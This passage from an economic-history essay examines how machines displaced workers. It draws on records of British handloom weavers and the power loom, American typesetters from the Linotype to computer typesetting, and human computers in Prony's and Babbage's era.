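
The products were not a random sample of American manufacturing. Wright's staff left out bicycles, for example, because nobody had ever made them by hand. This made sense for comparing methods, but it means the count of new tasks excludes work on entirely new products. The study also compared the most modern factories with the most primitive workshops, which exaggerates the typical change. Its gains would imply that labour productivity in manufacturing grew by about 1.8% a year over the nineteenth century, while Atack and colleagues put the actual rate at about 1.5%.

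According to later figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a representative shoe factory took 142.7 hours to make a hundred pairs in 1916, and by 1923 the same factory took a quarter less time. The shoes and the methods of counting differed from those of 1895, so the fall from 236 hours is only approximate. The Bureau also dates the first important sole-sewing machine to 1858 and the first use of steam in shoemaking to 1863, the year of the shoemaker's record. The order in which the 80 steam-powered tasks were mechanized remains unknown, however.

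Congress had the completed forms destroyed and no workers' names survive, so the study cannot show what happened to individual workers. Atack and colleagues think most of the machine operatives were not former artisans, but they base this on the general history of the period rather than on tracing individual careers.

They do describe what happened to blacksmiths, who made ploughs, rakes and tools until specialised factories began to make them much more cheaply. Some smithies turned to repairing such things, and others closed. By the end of the century so few were left in manufacturing that the census stopped counting them there. The smiths who turned to repair became maintenance workers, but they maintained the factories' products rather than the machines that had replaced them.

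## Wage and mill records: handloom weavers and the power loom

Carroll Wright's survey recorded each product only before and after mechanisation. For British cotton weaving, historians have records of wages, prices and loom speeds for much of the period from 1770 to 1860, so they can work out the order of events. Payroll books from an American mill also show each weaver's monthly output.

### Cheap yarn and good wages

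*The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) traces the power loom to a shortage of weavers. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. Spinning machines then made yarn cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand. The number of handloom weavers rose by 70% between 1788 and 1806, to 184,000, and in the best years they earned two or three times a labourer's pay.

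Allen checks contemporary reports of these earnings against a calculation. A manufacturer supplied the yarn, paid the weaver by the piece and sold the cloth, so

weekly earnings = (price of a piece − yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces per week.

Allen applies this calculation mainly to printer's cloth, a medium-quality cotton, and to a good male weaver working full time. Both methods show high earnings around 1800, but the rise starts at different times. In the contemporary reports, earnings grow quickly from 1770. In Allen's calculation, they are no higher than a labourer's in the late 1780s and early 1790s, and grow quickly only in the late 1790s.

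Not all the hand spinners who had lost their work to machines shared in this. Acemoglu and Johnson say that many took up weaving, which cost little to start. Allen stresses those who found no other work. Hand spinning had employed women in cottages all over England, and in the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett found Cotswold villages where women had no work because the blanket makers of Witney no longer sent out wool for spinning. Both accounts may be right, since weavers were needed in Lancashire but probably not in Gloucestershire.

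### Why a slow loom could pay

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, built and patented a power loom in the mid-1780s. The loom took two men to operate, and he spent about £30,000 on improvements without making it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803.

Even Horrocks's loom was slower than a person. Weavers measured speed in picks, single passes of the shuttle across the cloth. Allowing for stoppages, a good handloom weaver averaged 65 picks a minute and Horrocks's loom 35. But a mill could run for 12 to 14 hours a day, and its owner could hire women for less than handloom weavers earned. Another invention of 1803, the dressing machine, coated the warp (the lengthwise threads) with flour paste before it went on the loom. This saved the weaver enough time to run two looms with an assistant.

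Allen calculates how fast the looms had to be for a mill to be worth building. His model mill, with 100 looms and a steam engine, costs about £4,500. With dressing machines and the average prices of 1800 to 1814, it would have returned 10% a year over ten years at 36 picks a minute and 15% at 38, which is the range investors expected. At 30 picks the mill would have lost money, so Horrocks's loom, at 35, was only just fast enough.

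He then repeats the calculation as if handloom weavers had never earned more than building labourers. Cheaper hand-woven cloth would have lowered the price of a piece of printer's cloth from 279 pence to 249, a fall of only 11%. But yarn cost about 189 pence in either case, so the money left for everything else would have fallen by a third, from 90 pence to 60. Power looms would then have needed to average about 64 picks a minute, a speed they reached only around 1820. Without the dressing machine, they would have needed about 80.

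In terms of the task model, the spinning machines made hand weaving expensive, so even a poor weaving machine was worth buying, although people had become no worse at weaving. Allen also suggests that without the weavers' high earnings, nobody would have paid for the extra years of development, and the power loom might never have been invented. This is harder to accept, because Cartwright spent much of his money in the late 1780s, when by Allen's own calculation weavers earned no more than labourers. High earnings better explain when mills began to use the loom than why anyone first tried to build one.

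Allen also points to Ulster, where weavers still made linen by hand in the 1840s, although the power looms that wove cotton could weave linen with minor changes. A man there would work a handloom for a shilling a day. After the Famine, wages rose and Ulster's manufacturers began to install power looms. The timing fits Allen's argument, but power looms were also getting faster. The best cotton looms went from about 130 picks a minute in 1842 to 200 in 1860.

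In both industries, machines took over the coarser cloths first. British mills began with coarse calico because the early looms could manage it, moved on to printer's cloth in the first two decades of the century, and took up finer cloths as the looms improved. This order is the reverse of the one claimed if "least efficient" means slowest by hand. By Allen's figures, a good handloom weaver could make about 100 yards of coarse calico in a week but only 61 yards of printer's cloth, which has more threads to the inch. Allen calculates the power loom's profits only for printer's cloth, so his figures do not show how long fine cloth stayed on handlooms because machines could not weave it and how long because machine weaving cost too much.

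### The fall in earnings

The statistician George Wood compiled the standard series of cotton wages in 1910. Acemoglu and Johnson compare it with counts of weavers and looms, many of which come from parliamentary inquiries.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly earnings | Cotton factory workers' weekly earnings | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | 121 pence | few |
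| 1813 | 212,000 | – | – | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 124 pence | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 75 pence | – | – |
| 1833–34 | 250,000 | – | – | at least 100,000 |

Witnesses to a parliamentary committee in 1835 described the same fall in terms of food. Averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds from 1818 to 1825. Parliament held such inquiries because weavers were petitioning for help. The weavers therefore had a reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them reported much the same. The weekly figures may understate the fall, because weavers supposedly worked four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s they worked six days a week for 14 to 16 hours a day.

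Most of the collapse in handloom weavers' wages came before there were many power looms. Around 1820, a power loom averaged about as many picks a minute as a good handloom weaver and ran for perhaps one and a half times as many hours a week. The 14,150 power looms then in use could therefore do the work of 21,000 to 25,000 full-time hand weavers, about a tenth of the number in the trade. The early mills were barely covering their costs, so they could not have undercut hand weavers by much, although even a small amount of cheap cloth can lower the price of all cloth. The growing number of hand weavers seems a likelier cause. Almost anyone could enter the trade, and some 56,000 more people were weaving by hand in 1820 than in 1806.

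The power loom is a more plausible cause of falling handloom earnings after 1820 than before. The number of power looms rose about sevenfold in thirteen years, while handloom weavers' earnings fell by another quarter. It is uncertain how much more a power loom could produce than a handloom by then. Allen's speeds and hours imply roughly twice as much in the mid-1820s, far below the seven and a half times that Acemoglu and Johnson take from the historian David Landes. Allen compares the power loom with a good weaver working full time. Ordinary weavers were slower, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

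Hand weavers had by now lost the high earnings that made the first slow power looms profitable. But the looms were now about as fast as Allen calculates they needed to be to compete even with weavers on a labourer's wage. By the late 1840s the cotton handloom trade had largely gone, and a building labourer earned three or four times as much as the hand weavers who remained.

Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers' distress changed the mind of David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* saying that his opinion had changed considerably. He had rejected a similar argument that the economist John Barton put to him in 1817, so Acemoglu and Johnson point to what he saw afterwards. He entered Parliament in 1819 and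 sat on the committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting about their pay. Their explanation is plausible, but they admit that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. If he was thinking of the weavers, he was probably blaming machines for a fall in pay that had so far had other causes.

### The loom task by task

A weaver makes cloth by passing a crosswise thread, the weft, over and under the lengthwise threads, the warp. In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) broke this work into tasks and dated the inventions that took them over in American mills making coarse cotton.

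| Task | How often it came up | When a machine took it over |
|---|---|---|
| Raising and lowering warp threads (shedding), passing the shuttle (picking), pressing the weft into place (battening), letting off warp, taking up cloth | Continually | First power looms |
| Resetting the temples, which hold the cloth to its width | Every 6 inches of cloth | 1825 |
| Adjusting the tension of the warp | Every 960 picks | 1835 |
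| Noticing that the weft had broken or run out | About every 760 picks | Common from the 1870s |
| Replacing an empty bobbin of weft | Every 960 picks | Northrop loom, from 1895 |
| Mending a broken warp thread | Every 6,000 picks | Stayed with the weaver |

The power loom took over the five tasks in the first row together. They form a single cycle, and a machine that passed the shuttle but needed a person to raise the threads would probably have saved little labour. Machines took over the other tasks one at a time over the rest of the century, as the claim about stages predicts.

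Inventors generally automated the most frequent tasks first, however little time each repetition took. Replacing the bobbin was an exception. It was needed as often as adjusting the warp tension and took slightly longer, but inventors needed another sixty years to automate it. Adjusting the tension required a simple friction device, whereas replacing a bobbin meant taking an empty shuttle out of the loom and putting a full one in. Neither the frequency of a task nor the time it took a person would have been enough to predict when it would be automated, because the difficulty of building the machine also mattered.

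Bessen also built a model of how many looms one weaver could run. Suppose a bobbin lasts for five minutes of weaving and takes half a minute to change, and nothing else stops the loom. Each cycle lasts 5.5 minutes, so the loom runs for 5/5.5, or 91%, of the time. Each loom needs the weaver for half a minute per cycle, so one weaver could serve at most 5.5/0.5 = 11 looms.

If the loom runs twice as fast, the bobbin is empty after 2.5 minutes and the cycle lasts three. The weaver can now serve only six looms. Each loom makes more cloth, but the weaver's total output is the same as before, because six looms running at double speed for 83% of the time produce as much as eleven running at the old speed for 91%. If the weaver learns to change a bobbin in a quarter of a minute, they can serve up to 21 looms at the original speed, and total output doubles. Once weavers have no idle time, their output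 depends on how long they spend on each yard of cloth, and a faster loom does not reduce that time.

In practice, weavers stayed well below such limits. Threads break at random, so two looms often need attention at once, and a weaver has to watch for trouble as well as deal with it. At the Lawrence Company in Lowell, Massachusetts, weavers ran an average of 1.8 looms each in 1835 and 3.4 in 1855, about half the number that American weavers ran in 1902. The looms at Lowell hardly changed over those twenty years, and each made about as much cloth per hour in 1855 as in 1835.

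Bessen (2012), in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, concludes that much of the nineteenth century's growth in weavers' output per hour came from better workers, who spent less time watching their looms. According to figures from Bessen's article given by the blogger Pseudoerasmus (2017) in *Labour repression & the Indo-Japanese divergence*, cloth per hour of work grew about fiftyfold between 1800 and 1900, and about a quarter of this growth came from weavers running more looms. If the comparison starts in 1819, after the change from handloom to power loom, running more looms accounts for more than 60% of the growth. Most of the rest came from inventions, since Bessen finds that changes in wages and capital costs explain little. His 2008 draft had put the contribution of learning on the job lower, at about a third of the growth over the century.

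A weaver with one early power loom spent 70 to 75% of the time watching it. By 1900, a weaver with eight looms spent about 20% of the time watching them. Pseudoerasmus takes the change as evidence that employers made weavers work harder, whereas Bessen attributes it to skill. The Lowell payrolls give some support to Bessen. In 1842 the mills moved their weavers from two looms to three and had to slow the machines by about 15%, because even experienced weavers could not keep up. The mills took about a year and a half to restore the old speed, and in the meantime they cut the piece rate by 28% in all. If effort had been the main limit on output, weavers should have produced the most in the first months, when the pay per yard was highest, but their output per hour showed no clear rise until early 1844. New weavers also took longer to reach full speed on three or four looms than earlier recruits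 had on two.

Weavers may need skill to run more looms, but how many they run also depends on their bargaining power. By the early 1930s, weavers in Japan ran about six looms each, while weavers in India still ran two, as they had in 1910, although Indian mill workers had more experience on average than Japanese workers. Pseudoerasmus attributes the difference mainly to Indian workers' success in resisting larger assignments, including through strikes.

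In *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, Bessen argues that the power loom made some of the weaver's skills useless and increased the return to skill in the remaining tasks. Weavers at Lowell saw little of that return in their pay. Between 1835 and 1855, their hourly output of cloth rose by about 80%, but their hourly pay rose by less than 10%.

### Who worked the power looms

Few handloom weavers could have become power-loom weavers in the early years, because there were few jobs. In 1820, British cotton factories employed about 11,000 people in weaving, while 240,000 wove by hand. Around 86,000 power looms went into use over the next thirteen years. At two looms per weaver, they created about 43,000 jobs, enough for fewer than one in five of the hand weavers of 1820. Mill owners also preferred to hire women and children, while most of the remaining handloom weavers were adult men.

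Pay alone would have given these men a reason to move. The weavers in Allen's model mill earned 132 pence a week in 1818, more than the average handloom weaver earned two years later. Historians disagree about why so many stayed.

Landes thought weavers stayed at the handloom because they were obstinate and would not give up their independence for factory discipline. E. P. Thompson described the same attachment to independence with more sympathy. At home a family worked together and ate when it chose, and the children wound bobbins or checked the cloth for faults. A weaver who entered a mill became a "hand", which was a fall in status even after people had stopped thinking of factories as workhouses for pauper children. Thompson wrote that weavers resisted the mills "until poverty broke down all defences". Duncan Bythell, whose 1969 history of the handloom weavers Acemoglu and Johnson use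 throughout, emphasised the lack of other work before factories of all kinds expanded in the 1820s. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that independence mattered but give more weight to the shortage of jobs.

The job counts support Bythell's view for the period before the mid-1820s, because the mills could not have employed more than a small fraction of the weavers, however willing they were. The evidence for the 1830s is less clear. Factory work was growing and still paid much better than the handloom, yet about 250,000 people were weaving by hand in 1834. Weavers' reluctance to enter the mills could explain this, but so could employers' preference for women and children, and the wage series does not distinguish between these explanations.

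People also moved in and out of the trade while the total held steady. If working lives lasted about forty years and weavers' ages were evenly spread, retirement would have removed fewer than two fifths of the weavers by the late 1840s, even if nobody had taken up the handloom after 1834. Since the trade had largely gone by then, many others must have left it for different work or for none, or died before old age. Neither the wage series nor the counts show which. If a weaver kept working his handloom at home while his daughter took a job at a power loom, the figures would include both but not show that they shared a household.

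Mill accounts are little better for this purpose, because they cover people only while they worked at the mill. The Lowell payrolls do not list weavers' previous work. Bessen had to infer whether a weaver was experienced from her starting pay, which was either piece rates or the daily rate for learners, but this does not show whether she had ever used a handloom.

W. E. Hickson, who investigated the trade for the government in 1840, did distinguish between younger and older weavers. He believed that the young men were either earning better wages or leaving the trade, and that the people most in need of pity were the old, "of whom there are many", who had stayed on in the hope of better times. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older general history, quotes him to support the view that weavers clung to their liberty. His opinion fits at least as well with a simpler explanation, that younger men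 could change trades more easily.

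## Union and trade records: typesetters from the Linotype to the computer

American typesetters did much better than British handloom weavers, few of whom could have found work at a power loom. Trained printers ran nearly all the Linotypes, for shorter hours and at least the same daily pay, and demand for their work soon grew. The records of their union, the International Typographical Union, cover this change and a second one after the Second World War, when computers nearly ended the trade.

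### The tasks of a hand compositor

Southward's 1890 paper *Type-Composing Machines* divided typesetting into several tasks. The compositor read the copy, often in poor handwriting, and supplied the punctuation. He picked up the letters one by one and lined them up in a small metal frame called a stick. Near the end of each line he decided whether to divide a word, then justified the line by swapping the spaces between words for wider or narrower ones until it exactly filled the stick. The lines then had to be assembled into pages. After printing, someone had to distribute the type, returning every letter to its compartment in the case.

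An ordinary compositor could set and justify 1,200 to 1,500 letters an hour, or distribute 5,000 back into the case. At 1,250 an hour, setting 1,000 letters took 48 minutes and distributing them took 12, which matches Southward's overall average of 1,000 letters an hour.

Printing presses became very fast during the nineteenth century, but typesetting stayed slow (Library of Congress, 2022). Inventors trying to speed it up patented about 150 devices in Britain alone. In most of these, pressing a key released a letter from a channel, and the letter slid down to join a line. The historian Ellic Howe wrote that such machines could set at least 6,000 letters an hour, three times the output of a really fast hand compositor (quoted in History of Information, *Why Linotype Succeeded*). But people still had to justify the lines and, in most cases, distribute the type.

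Justifying and distributing the type used up most of the saving. A fast compositor setting 2,000 letters an hour would take 30 minutes to set and justify a thousand letters and 12 to distribute them, or 42 in total. A machine operator would set them in 10 minutes, but a second person working at the same pace would take another 10 to justify them, and distribution would still take 12. The total would be 32 minutes, only a quarter less than by hand, and the owner would also have to pay for the machine and its frequent breakdowns.

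The machines paid only if the owner could get the type distributed cheaply, by boys, girls or women. The London Society of Compositors would not allow this, so London printers rarely used them, while some provincial newspapers did. Cheap distribution also caused errors. If a child dropped a letter into the wrong channel, the machine later set it in the wrong word, and someone had to correct the proof.

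Inventors had started with setting type, the slowest task by hand, as one version of the order claim predicts. But distribution, the job of returning used type to its case, held them back, even though compositors did it about four times as fast as they set type.

### How the Linotype removed a task

The Linotype held moulds instead of letters. When the operator pressed a key, a mould dropped into line, and wedges between the words spread the line to the right width. The machine pumped molten metal against the moulds to cast the whole line as one solid piece, then returned the moulds to their places. Printers melted the lines down after use, so they no longer had to distribute type (sort it back into its cases) or pay to replace worn type.

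A rival machine, the Thorne, solved the same problem with small nicks in the sides of its letters, which let each letter fall only into its own channel. Southward favoured the Thorne, thought the Linotype unsuitable for good books, and believed that no machine could ever justify lines wholly automatically. The company selling the Thorne sent out his paper as a pamphlet, so at least the publisher had an interest in his conclusions. By about that time, according to a trade article reproduced by Today in Science History, Linotypes had been doing practically all the compositors' former work at the *New York Tribune* for more than two years.

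The Linotype ended the work of returning used type to its case and did most of the justifying, but the operator still had to read the copy, punctuate it and divide words. Proofreading and page makeup were still done by hand.

### Printers at the keyboard

The main record of what followed is Barnett's study, first published in 1904 and reprinted in 1926 with three studies of other machines. Barnett measures type in ems, each about the width of two letters. A hand compositor averaged no more than 1,000 ems an hour, while a Linotype operator averaged 4,000 to 6,000. Barnett's hand compositors seem faster than Southward's, so comparing hand and machine speeds is safer within each source than between the two.

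Barnett estimated that the Linotypes of 1904 could do the work of 36,000 hand compositors. He started with 7,500 machines, each doing the work of four people, which makes 30,000. Many offices ran two or three shifts, with about 1.5 operators to each machine, which raises the figure to 45,000. Operators worked about eight hours a day where hand compositors had worked ten, which lowers it by a fifth to 36,000. Since the machines needed some 11,000 operators, about 25,000 jobs would have disappeared if the amount of typesetting had stayed the same.

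The actual loss was much smaller. In 1895 the secretary of the New York union reported on fifteen offices that had installed 293 Linotypes. The offices had employed 1,512 regular printers before the machines and 968 afterwards, a fall of 544, or fewer than two for each machine. Between 300 and 400 of those who stayed were running the Linotypes, so roughly 850 to 950 hand-composition jobs had gone.

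As typesetting became cheaper, newspapers soon had more of it done. They stopped buying columns of ready-cast print, which they had used only to save money, and editors became more willing to throw away type already set. After about 1896, publishers competed by making their papers larger. This helped compositors more than cutting the price of the paper would have, because selling more copies of the same pages adds work only in the press room. The trade generally believed that by 1900, newspaper offices that had bought Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers as before. Some of these jobs were in proofreading and page make-up, which every extra page required and the Linotype had not sped up.

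The union had decided early not to oppose the Linotype. In 1889, when fewer than 200 Linotypes existed, it ruled that only trained printers should run typesetting machines and told its local branches to set the wages. Many printers were reluctant to learn at first. Branches later agreed with employers on lower wages for a learning period, and some larger branches bought or rented machines for members to practise on. Until 1903 the union kept apprentices almost entirely off the Linotype so that displaced compositors would have the first chance to work on it.

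Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the good outcome to the union's strength. Barnett disagreed, mainly because non-union offices, which were free to hire anyone, hired printers too. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Hand compositors could use almost everything they knew at the Linotype, except where each letter lay in the case, but they had to apply that knowledge faster.

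The cost of the machine made this skill more valuable. Suppose a printer earns $4 a day, an untrained typist earns $2, and the machine costs $4 a day in interest, rent, power and repairs. If the printer sets 32,000 ems a day, each thousand ems costs 25 cents. The typist has to set 24,000 ems, three quarters of the printer's output, to match that cost. If the machine cost nothing, the typist would have to set only half the printer's output.

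Machine operators in the ten largest cities earned about 20% more per hour in 1904 than hand compositors had in 1891. They earned somewhat more per day, although their workday was two hours shorter, but they found the work far more exhausting. The union tried to restrict bonuses and output quotas, but this had little effect on how fast operators worked.

From 1894 to 1896, when a depression coincided with the fastest spread of the Linotype, many printers had no work. In several cities the union limited members to five days a week so that others could work the remaining days. Some displaced men formed partnerships and sold hand-set type to publishers below the union rate. Those who lost their jobs for good were mostly older compositors who could not reach the required speed and had done little except set plain text. Some moved to small towns without Linotypes, and others left printing.

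Younger men from other parts of the trade took many of the machine jobs. Barnett found that displaced compositors filled some of the places these men left, but newcomers filled most of them. The number of skilled printers therefore rose even as some displaced compositors left the trade. In this trade, the persons claim holds for many compositors, especially the younger ones, but fails for much of the older generation.

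### Tape, film and computers

For the next half-century, a reporter usually typed a newspaper story and a Linotype operator typed it again. The second wave of machines removed the operator's typing and most of the tasks that the Linotype had left to people.

The teletypesetter, which developed from the printing telegraph, separated the keyboard from the casting machine. A typist punched a paper tape, which then controlled the caster. This saved only a little labour when a newspaper punched its own tape. But by 1951 news agencies such as the Associated Press were selling stories on tape, so one typist could set the same story for every newspaper that bought it. The telegraphers' union represented the people who punched these tapes, so the new keyboard work was largely outside the compositors' trade.

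Phototypesetting replaced metal type by projecting letters onto film or photographic paper. Computers took over justification, including hyphenating words at the ends of lines. Finally, reporters and editors began typing stories directly into a computer that controlled the typesetting machine, so nobody had to retype them.

Printers in New York held off most of these changes for a quarter of a century. *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) traces the dispute through newspaper reports and an earlier history of the union's New York branch. From 1948 the branch's contracts barred newspapers from using new typesetting processes except during a strike. As a result, New York's daily papers had no teletypesetters in their composing rooms until at least 1955, when about 3,000 were in use elsewhere in the country.

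The branch then accepted the machines on terms that made them expensive. Under a 1961 agreement, a paper had to train twice as many tape operators as it needed, for 70 weeks, on full union wages. A paper that wanted ten operators would have paid 20 trainees a combined total of about 27 years' wages, plus $2,000 a student for the course. By 1962 only papers that also printed editions outside New York had found tape worth using.

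That December the printers went on strike, partly over the use of agency tape for stock tables, and the strike shut the city's daily papers for 114 days. In 1965 they won a veto over new automated equipment and an agreement that all direct savings from outside tape would go into a union fund. Under the task model's adoption rule, a firm that hands over the whole saving has no reason to buy the machine. When the *Long Island Star-Journal* argued that it could not survive without automation, the union branch refused to accept it and went on strike in 1968, and the paper closed.

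The printers' position collapsed in 1974. The *Daily News* had installed phototypesetting machines and staffed them with people from outside the union. When the printers slowed their work, these people set the paper instead. The printers walked out, the other unions crossed their picket line, and the *News* kept publishing. The branch settled after 16 days.

The 1974 contract let the papers automate their composing rooms as they wished. In return it guaranteed a job for life to every regular printer or substitute who stayed, and offered up to $15,000 to those who retired early. It was approved by 96% of those voting, whereas in 1961 members had first rejected and then only narrowly approved a contract that allowed a limited amount of new equipment. This suggests they had been protecting their incomes more than the Linotype, though they also had little bargaining power left by 1974. *The New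 York Times* printed its last issue set on Linotypes in July 1978.

Printers had used contracts to preserve work long before this. Once one office had set an advertisement, it could send cheap moulds of it to other newspapers, which then didn't need to set the type themselves. The union got publishers to pay their own printers to set the advertisement again, which printers called "setting bogus". The type usually went straight back to be melted. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Newspaper Publishers Ass'n v. National Labor Relations Board*, the union had tried to keep such work since at least 1872, when publishers paid by the piece and printers lost money on every advertisement set elsewhere. The Court ruled in that 1953 case that demanding pay for bogus was not an unfair labour practice. Bogus kept up printers' hours without adding anything to the newspaper, so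 employment figures for composing rooms overstate how much typesetting publishers needed.

The APWU article *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003) describes how the guaranteed jobs ended at the *Washington Post*. The paper had about 1,000 printers in 1974, when it signed a similar contract. By October 1980, when it printed its last Linotype page, buyouts had helped reduce that number to about 500. All of the remaining printers had learned to cut and paste strips of film into pages. The last of them agreed to leave soon after a later contract expired in 2000.

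Hochwald's dissertation on the New York newspaper industry describes a shift from skilled manual jobs, traditionally held by men, to clerical jobs regarded as women's work and to professional and technical jobs held by both sexes. This is fairly good evidence that new roles appeared. There is much less evidence that the displaced printers moved into them, since the guarantees mostly paid printers to stay until they retired or took a buyout.

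### Why the two waves ended differently

The union's bargaining power alone cannot explain the difference. The union was powerful in New York in the 1960s, when the trade was about to collapse, and printers in the 1890s got the Linotype jobs even where there was no union. In the second wave, the union's power seems to have affected when the machines arrived and what the printers received in return.

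Union strength may also have made the machines more attractive to employers. Kalleberg, Wallace and Raffalovich (1984), in *Accounting for Labor's Share*, found that strong unions raised labour's share of income in American printing between 1946 and 1978, especially in the earlier years. Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, link the arrival of computerised typesetting in large printing firms to a steady fall in profit margins after the war. High wages would have strengthened the case for buying machines, as they did in British weaving. New York's work rules weakened that case, but most American newspapers did not have those rules.

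Parker gives a different reason for the resistance. In a union with a single occupation, a machine threatens all the members, so they fight it, while a union with many occupations also has members who gain. This explanation fits New York well but is less convincing for the 1890s, when the same union accepted the Linotype. The union still included pressmen and other trades when it adopted its policy, but it kept the policy after they had left.

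Barnett's other studies provide a wider comparison. The table below gives the number of hand workers whose output one machine operator could match.

| Machine | Hand workers matched | Demand | Use of the old skill at the machine | Union policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Grew as typesetting became cheaper | Nearly all | Accepted | Few printers left the trade |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | Grew, mostly for other reasons | Some | One union accepted, another resisted | Few blowers left the trade |
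| Stone-planer | 8 | Did not grow | Some | Resisted | About half of stonecutters out of the trade by 1915, partly because of other tools |
| Owens automatic bottle machine | 18 | Grew fast, mostly because tastes changed | Almost none | Cut the rates for hand work | With later automatic machines, skilled jobs fell from nearly 10,000 to 1,500 between 1907 and 1924 |

Barnett concluded that unions could do little to limit how many people a machine displaced but were better at protecting the wages of those who stayed. Four cases are too few to separate the causes, but they show that growing demand was not enough to protect jobs. Bottle blowers lost most of their jobs even though bottle production rose by 60% in less than twenty years.

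Computer typesetting resembled the Owens machine more than the Linotype. Competition from television made demand for newspapers weaker than in the 1890s, but faster growth would probably not have saved the compositors' jobs. The Linotype cut the time needed to set a column to about a quarter, so newspapers could restore much of the lost work by adding pages. Once reporters' own typing set the column, a compositor spent almost no time on it, and a paper could double its pages without needing anyone to retype them.

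The best explanation for the difference is therefore whether the machine still needed the compositor's skill. The Linotype needed someone who could read copy, punctuate it and divide words at speed. By the late 1970s, a reporter or editor did the reading and punctuating, and a computer divided the words. *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft* found a clear erosion of skill in composing rooms between 1931 and 1978, according to *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs In the Printing Industry*, a later article on training for the trade.

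The union's power also came from its members' skill. The 1962 strike stopped the New York papers because their owners could not produce them without printers. By 1974 the *Daily News* could publish without them, and a 16-day strike did not close it as it once would have.

### People outside the union's records

Union records are most complete for people who kept their jobs and paid their dues. In 1904 members made up over 92% of the machine workers the union counted, but Barnett acknowledged that the count missed more non-members than members. He gave no figures for who ran the Linotypes in non-union shops, although his case against Gompers depends heavily on those shops. The 1895 New York survey has a similar gap. Its fifteen offices had used 396 substitutes in addition to their regular printers before the Linotype, and Barnett did not report how many still had work afterwards.

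Women are even harder to trace. They made up about 15% of American printers and compositors in the 1900 census, but only 5% of machine operators in the union's 1904 count. Barnett took the low figure as evidence that employers were not replacing men with lower-paid women. It could also mean that women who had set type by hand were less likely than men to become machine operators. The two counts cover different groups of workers, so comparing them cannot confirm either explanation.

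The union's total membership also doesn't show what happened to individuals. It fell from about 120,000 in the late 1960s to 45,000 in 1986, when the union merged with the Communications Workers of America. If printers' working lives lasted forty years, their ages were evenly spread and nobody joined, retirement alone would have reduced membership to about 66,000 in eighteen years. On these rough assumptions, retirement could account for most of the decline, and perhaps 20,000 more people left early. The totals do not separate printers who took a buyout at 60 from those who lost their jobs at 40 or those who kept working in shops that had dropped the union.

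## Records of calculating offices: human computers

In 1945 the US Army chose six women to program ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. They had been calculating the paths of artillery shells for the Army, and they are the best-known workers to have moved to the machine that replaced them. Organised groups of people had done this kind of calculation for well over a century, and the records of their offices show how machines took over the tasks and how unusual the six women's move was.

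### Prony's tables

Prony began his tables in 1791 to show off France's new decimal measures. Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* describes a plan for some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra broke them down into numerical steps. Seventy or eighty others, who knew only elementary arithmetic, did the adding and subtracting. History of Information's *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers* puts this last group at about ninety and reports that it included hairdressers who had lost their work after the Revolution.

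The hairdressers could produce logarithms by using the method of differences, which is easier to see with cube numbers. In the table below, each difference is the number to its left minus the number above that number.

| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | – | – |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 12 | – |
| 4 | 64 | 37 | 18 | 6 |
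| 5 | 125 | 61 | 24 | 6 |
| 6 | 216 | 91 | 30 | 6 |

The third difference is always 6. Adding from right to left, starting in the bottom row, gives the cube of 7 without multiplication: 30 + 6 = 36, then 91 + 36 = 127, then 216 + 127 = 343. Someone who had never heard of a cube could continue the table indefinitely.

Logarithms are less convenient because none of their differences is exactly constant. But over a short stretch of the table, the higher differences change so little that a worker can treat one as constant and still get every figure right to the required decimal place. Prony still needed the people with more mathematical knowledge in his upper sections to decide how long each stretch could be and calculate its starting row.

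Mistakes also spread to later results. If a worker wrote 37 instead of 36 in the example, the cube of 7 would be too high by 1, the cube of 8 by 3 and the cube of 9 by 6.

### Babbage's engine and the desk calculator

In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), Babbage used Prony's office to argue that employers could divide mental labour just as they divided manual labour. He stressed that this let them pay for exactly as much skill as each step needed, whereas a mathematician who did the whole job would earn a mathematician's pay even for simple addition.

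Babbage was building an engine to replace the lowest section. It worked by differences, a principle he explained with clocks whose strokes gave the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on. He reported that his first model had reached three-figure numbers. In an 1822 letter that Daston quotes, he expected the mathematicians and algebraists to keep their work, with other people needed only to copy down the engine's results "as fast as they were able".

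Babbage's point about pay also weakened the case for his engine. A machine would have saved expensive hours if mathematicians had done the adding. Prony's division of the work made the adding simple enough for a machine, but it also made it cheap to keep using people.

Babbage never finished the engine, and observatories kept hiring human computers. Greenwich hired seventeen-year-old Edwin Dunkin in 1838. On his first day he worked from eight in the morning until eight at night, filling in printed forms for calculating the position of Mercury. He later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society, but many of the lowest-paid teenagers did not stay long. Dunkin's father had done similar work at home in Cornwall until 1831, when the office that published the *Nautical Almanac* brought its computers together in London. Like many handloom weavers, he valued his independence, and he regretted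 the move for the rest of his life.

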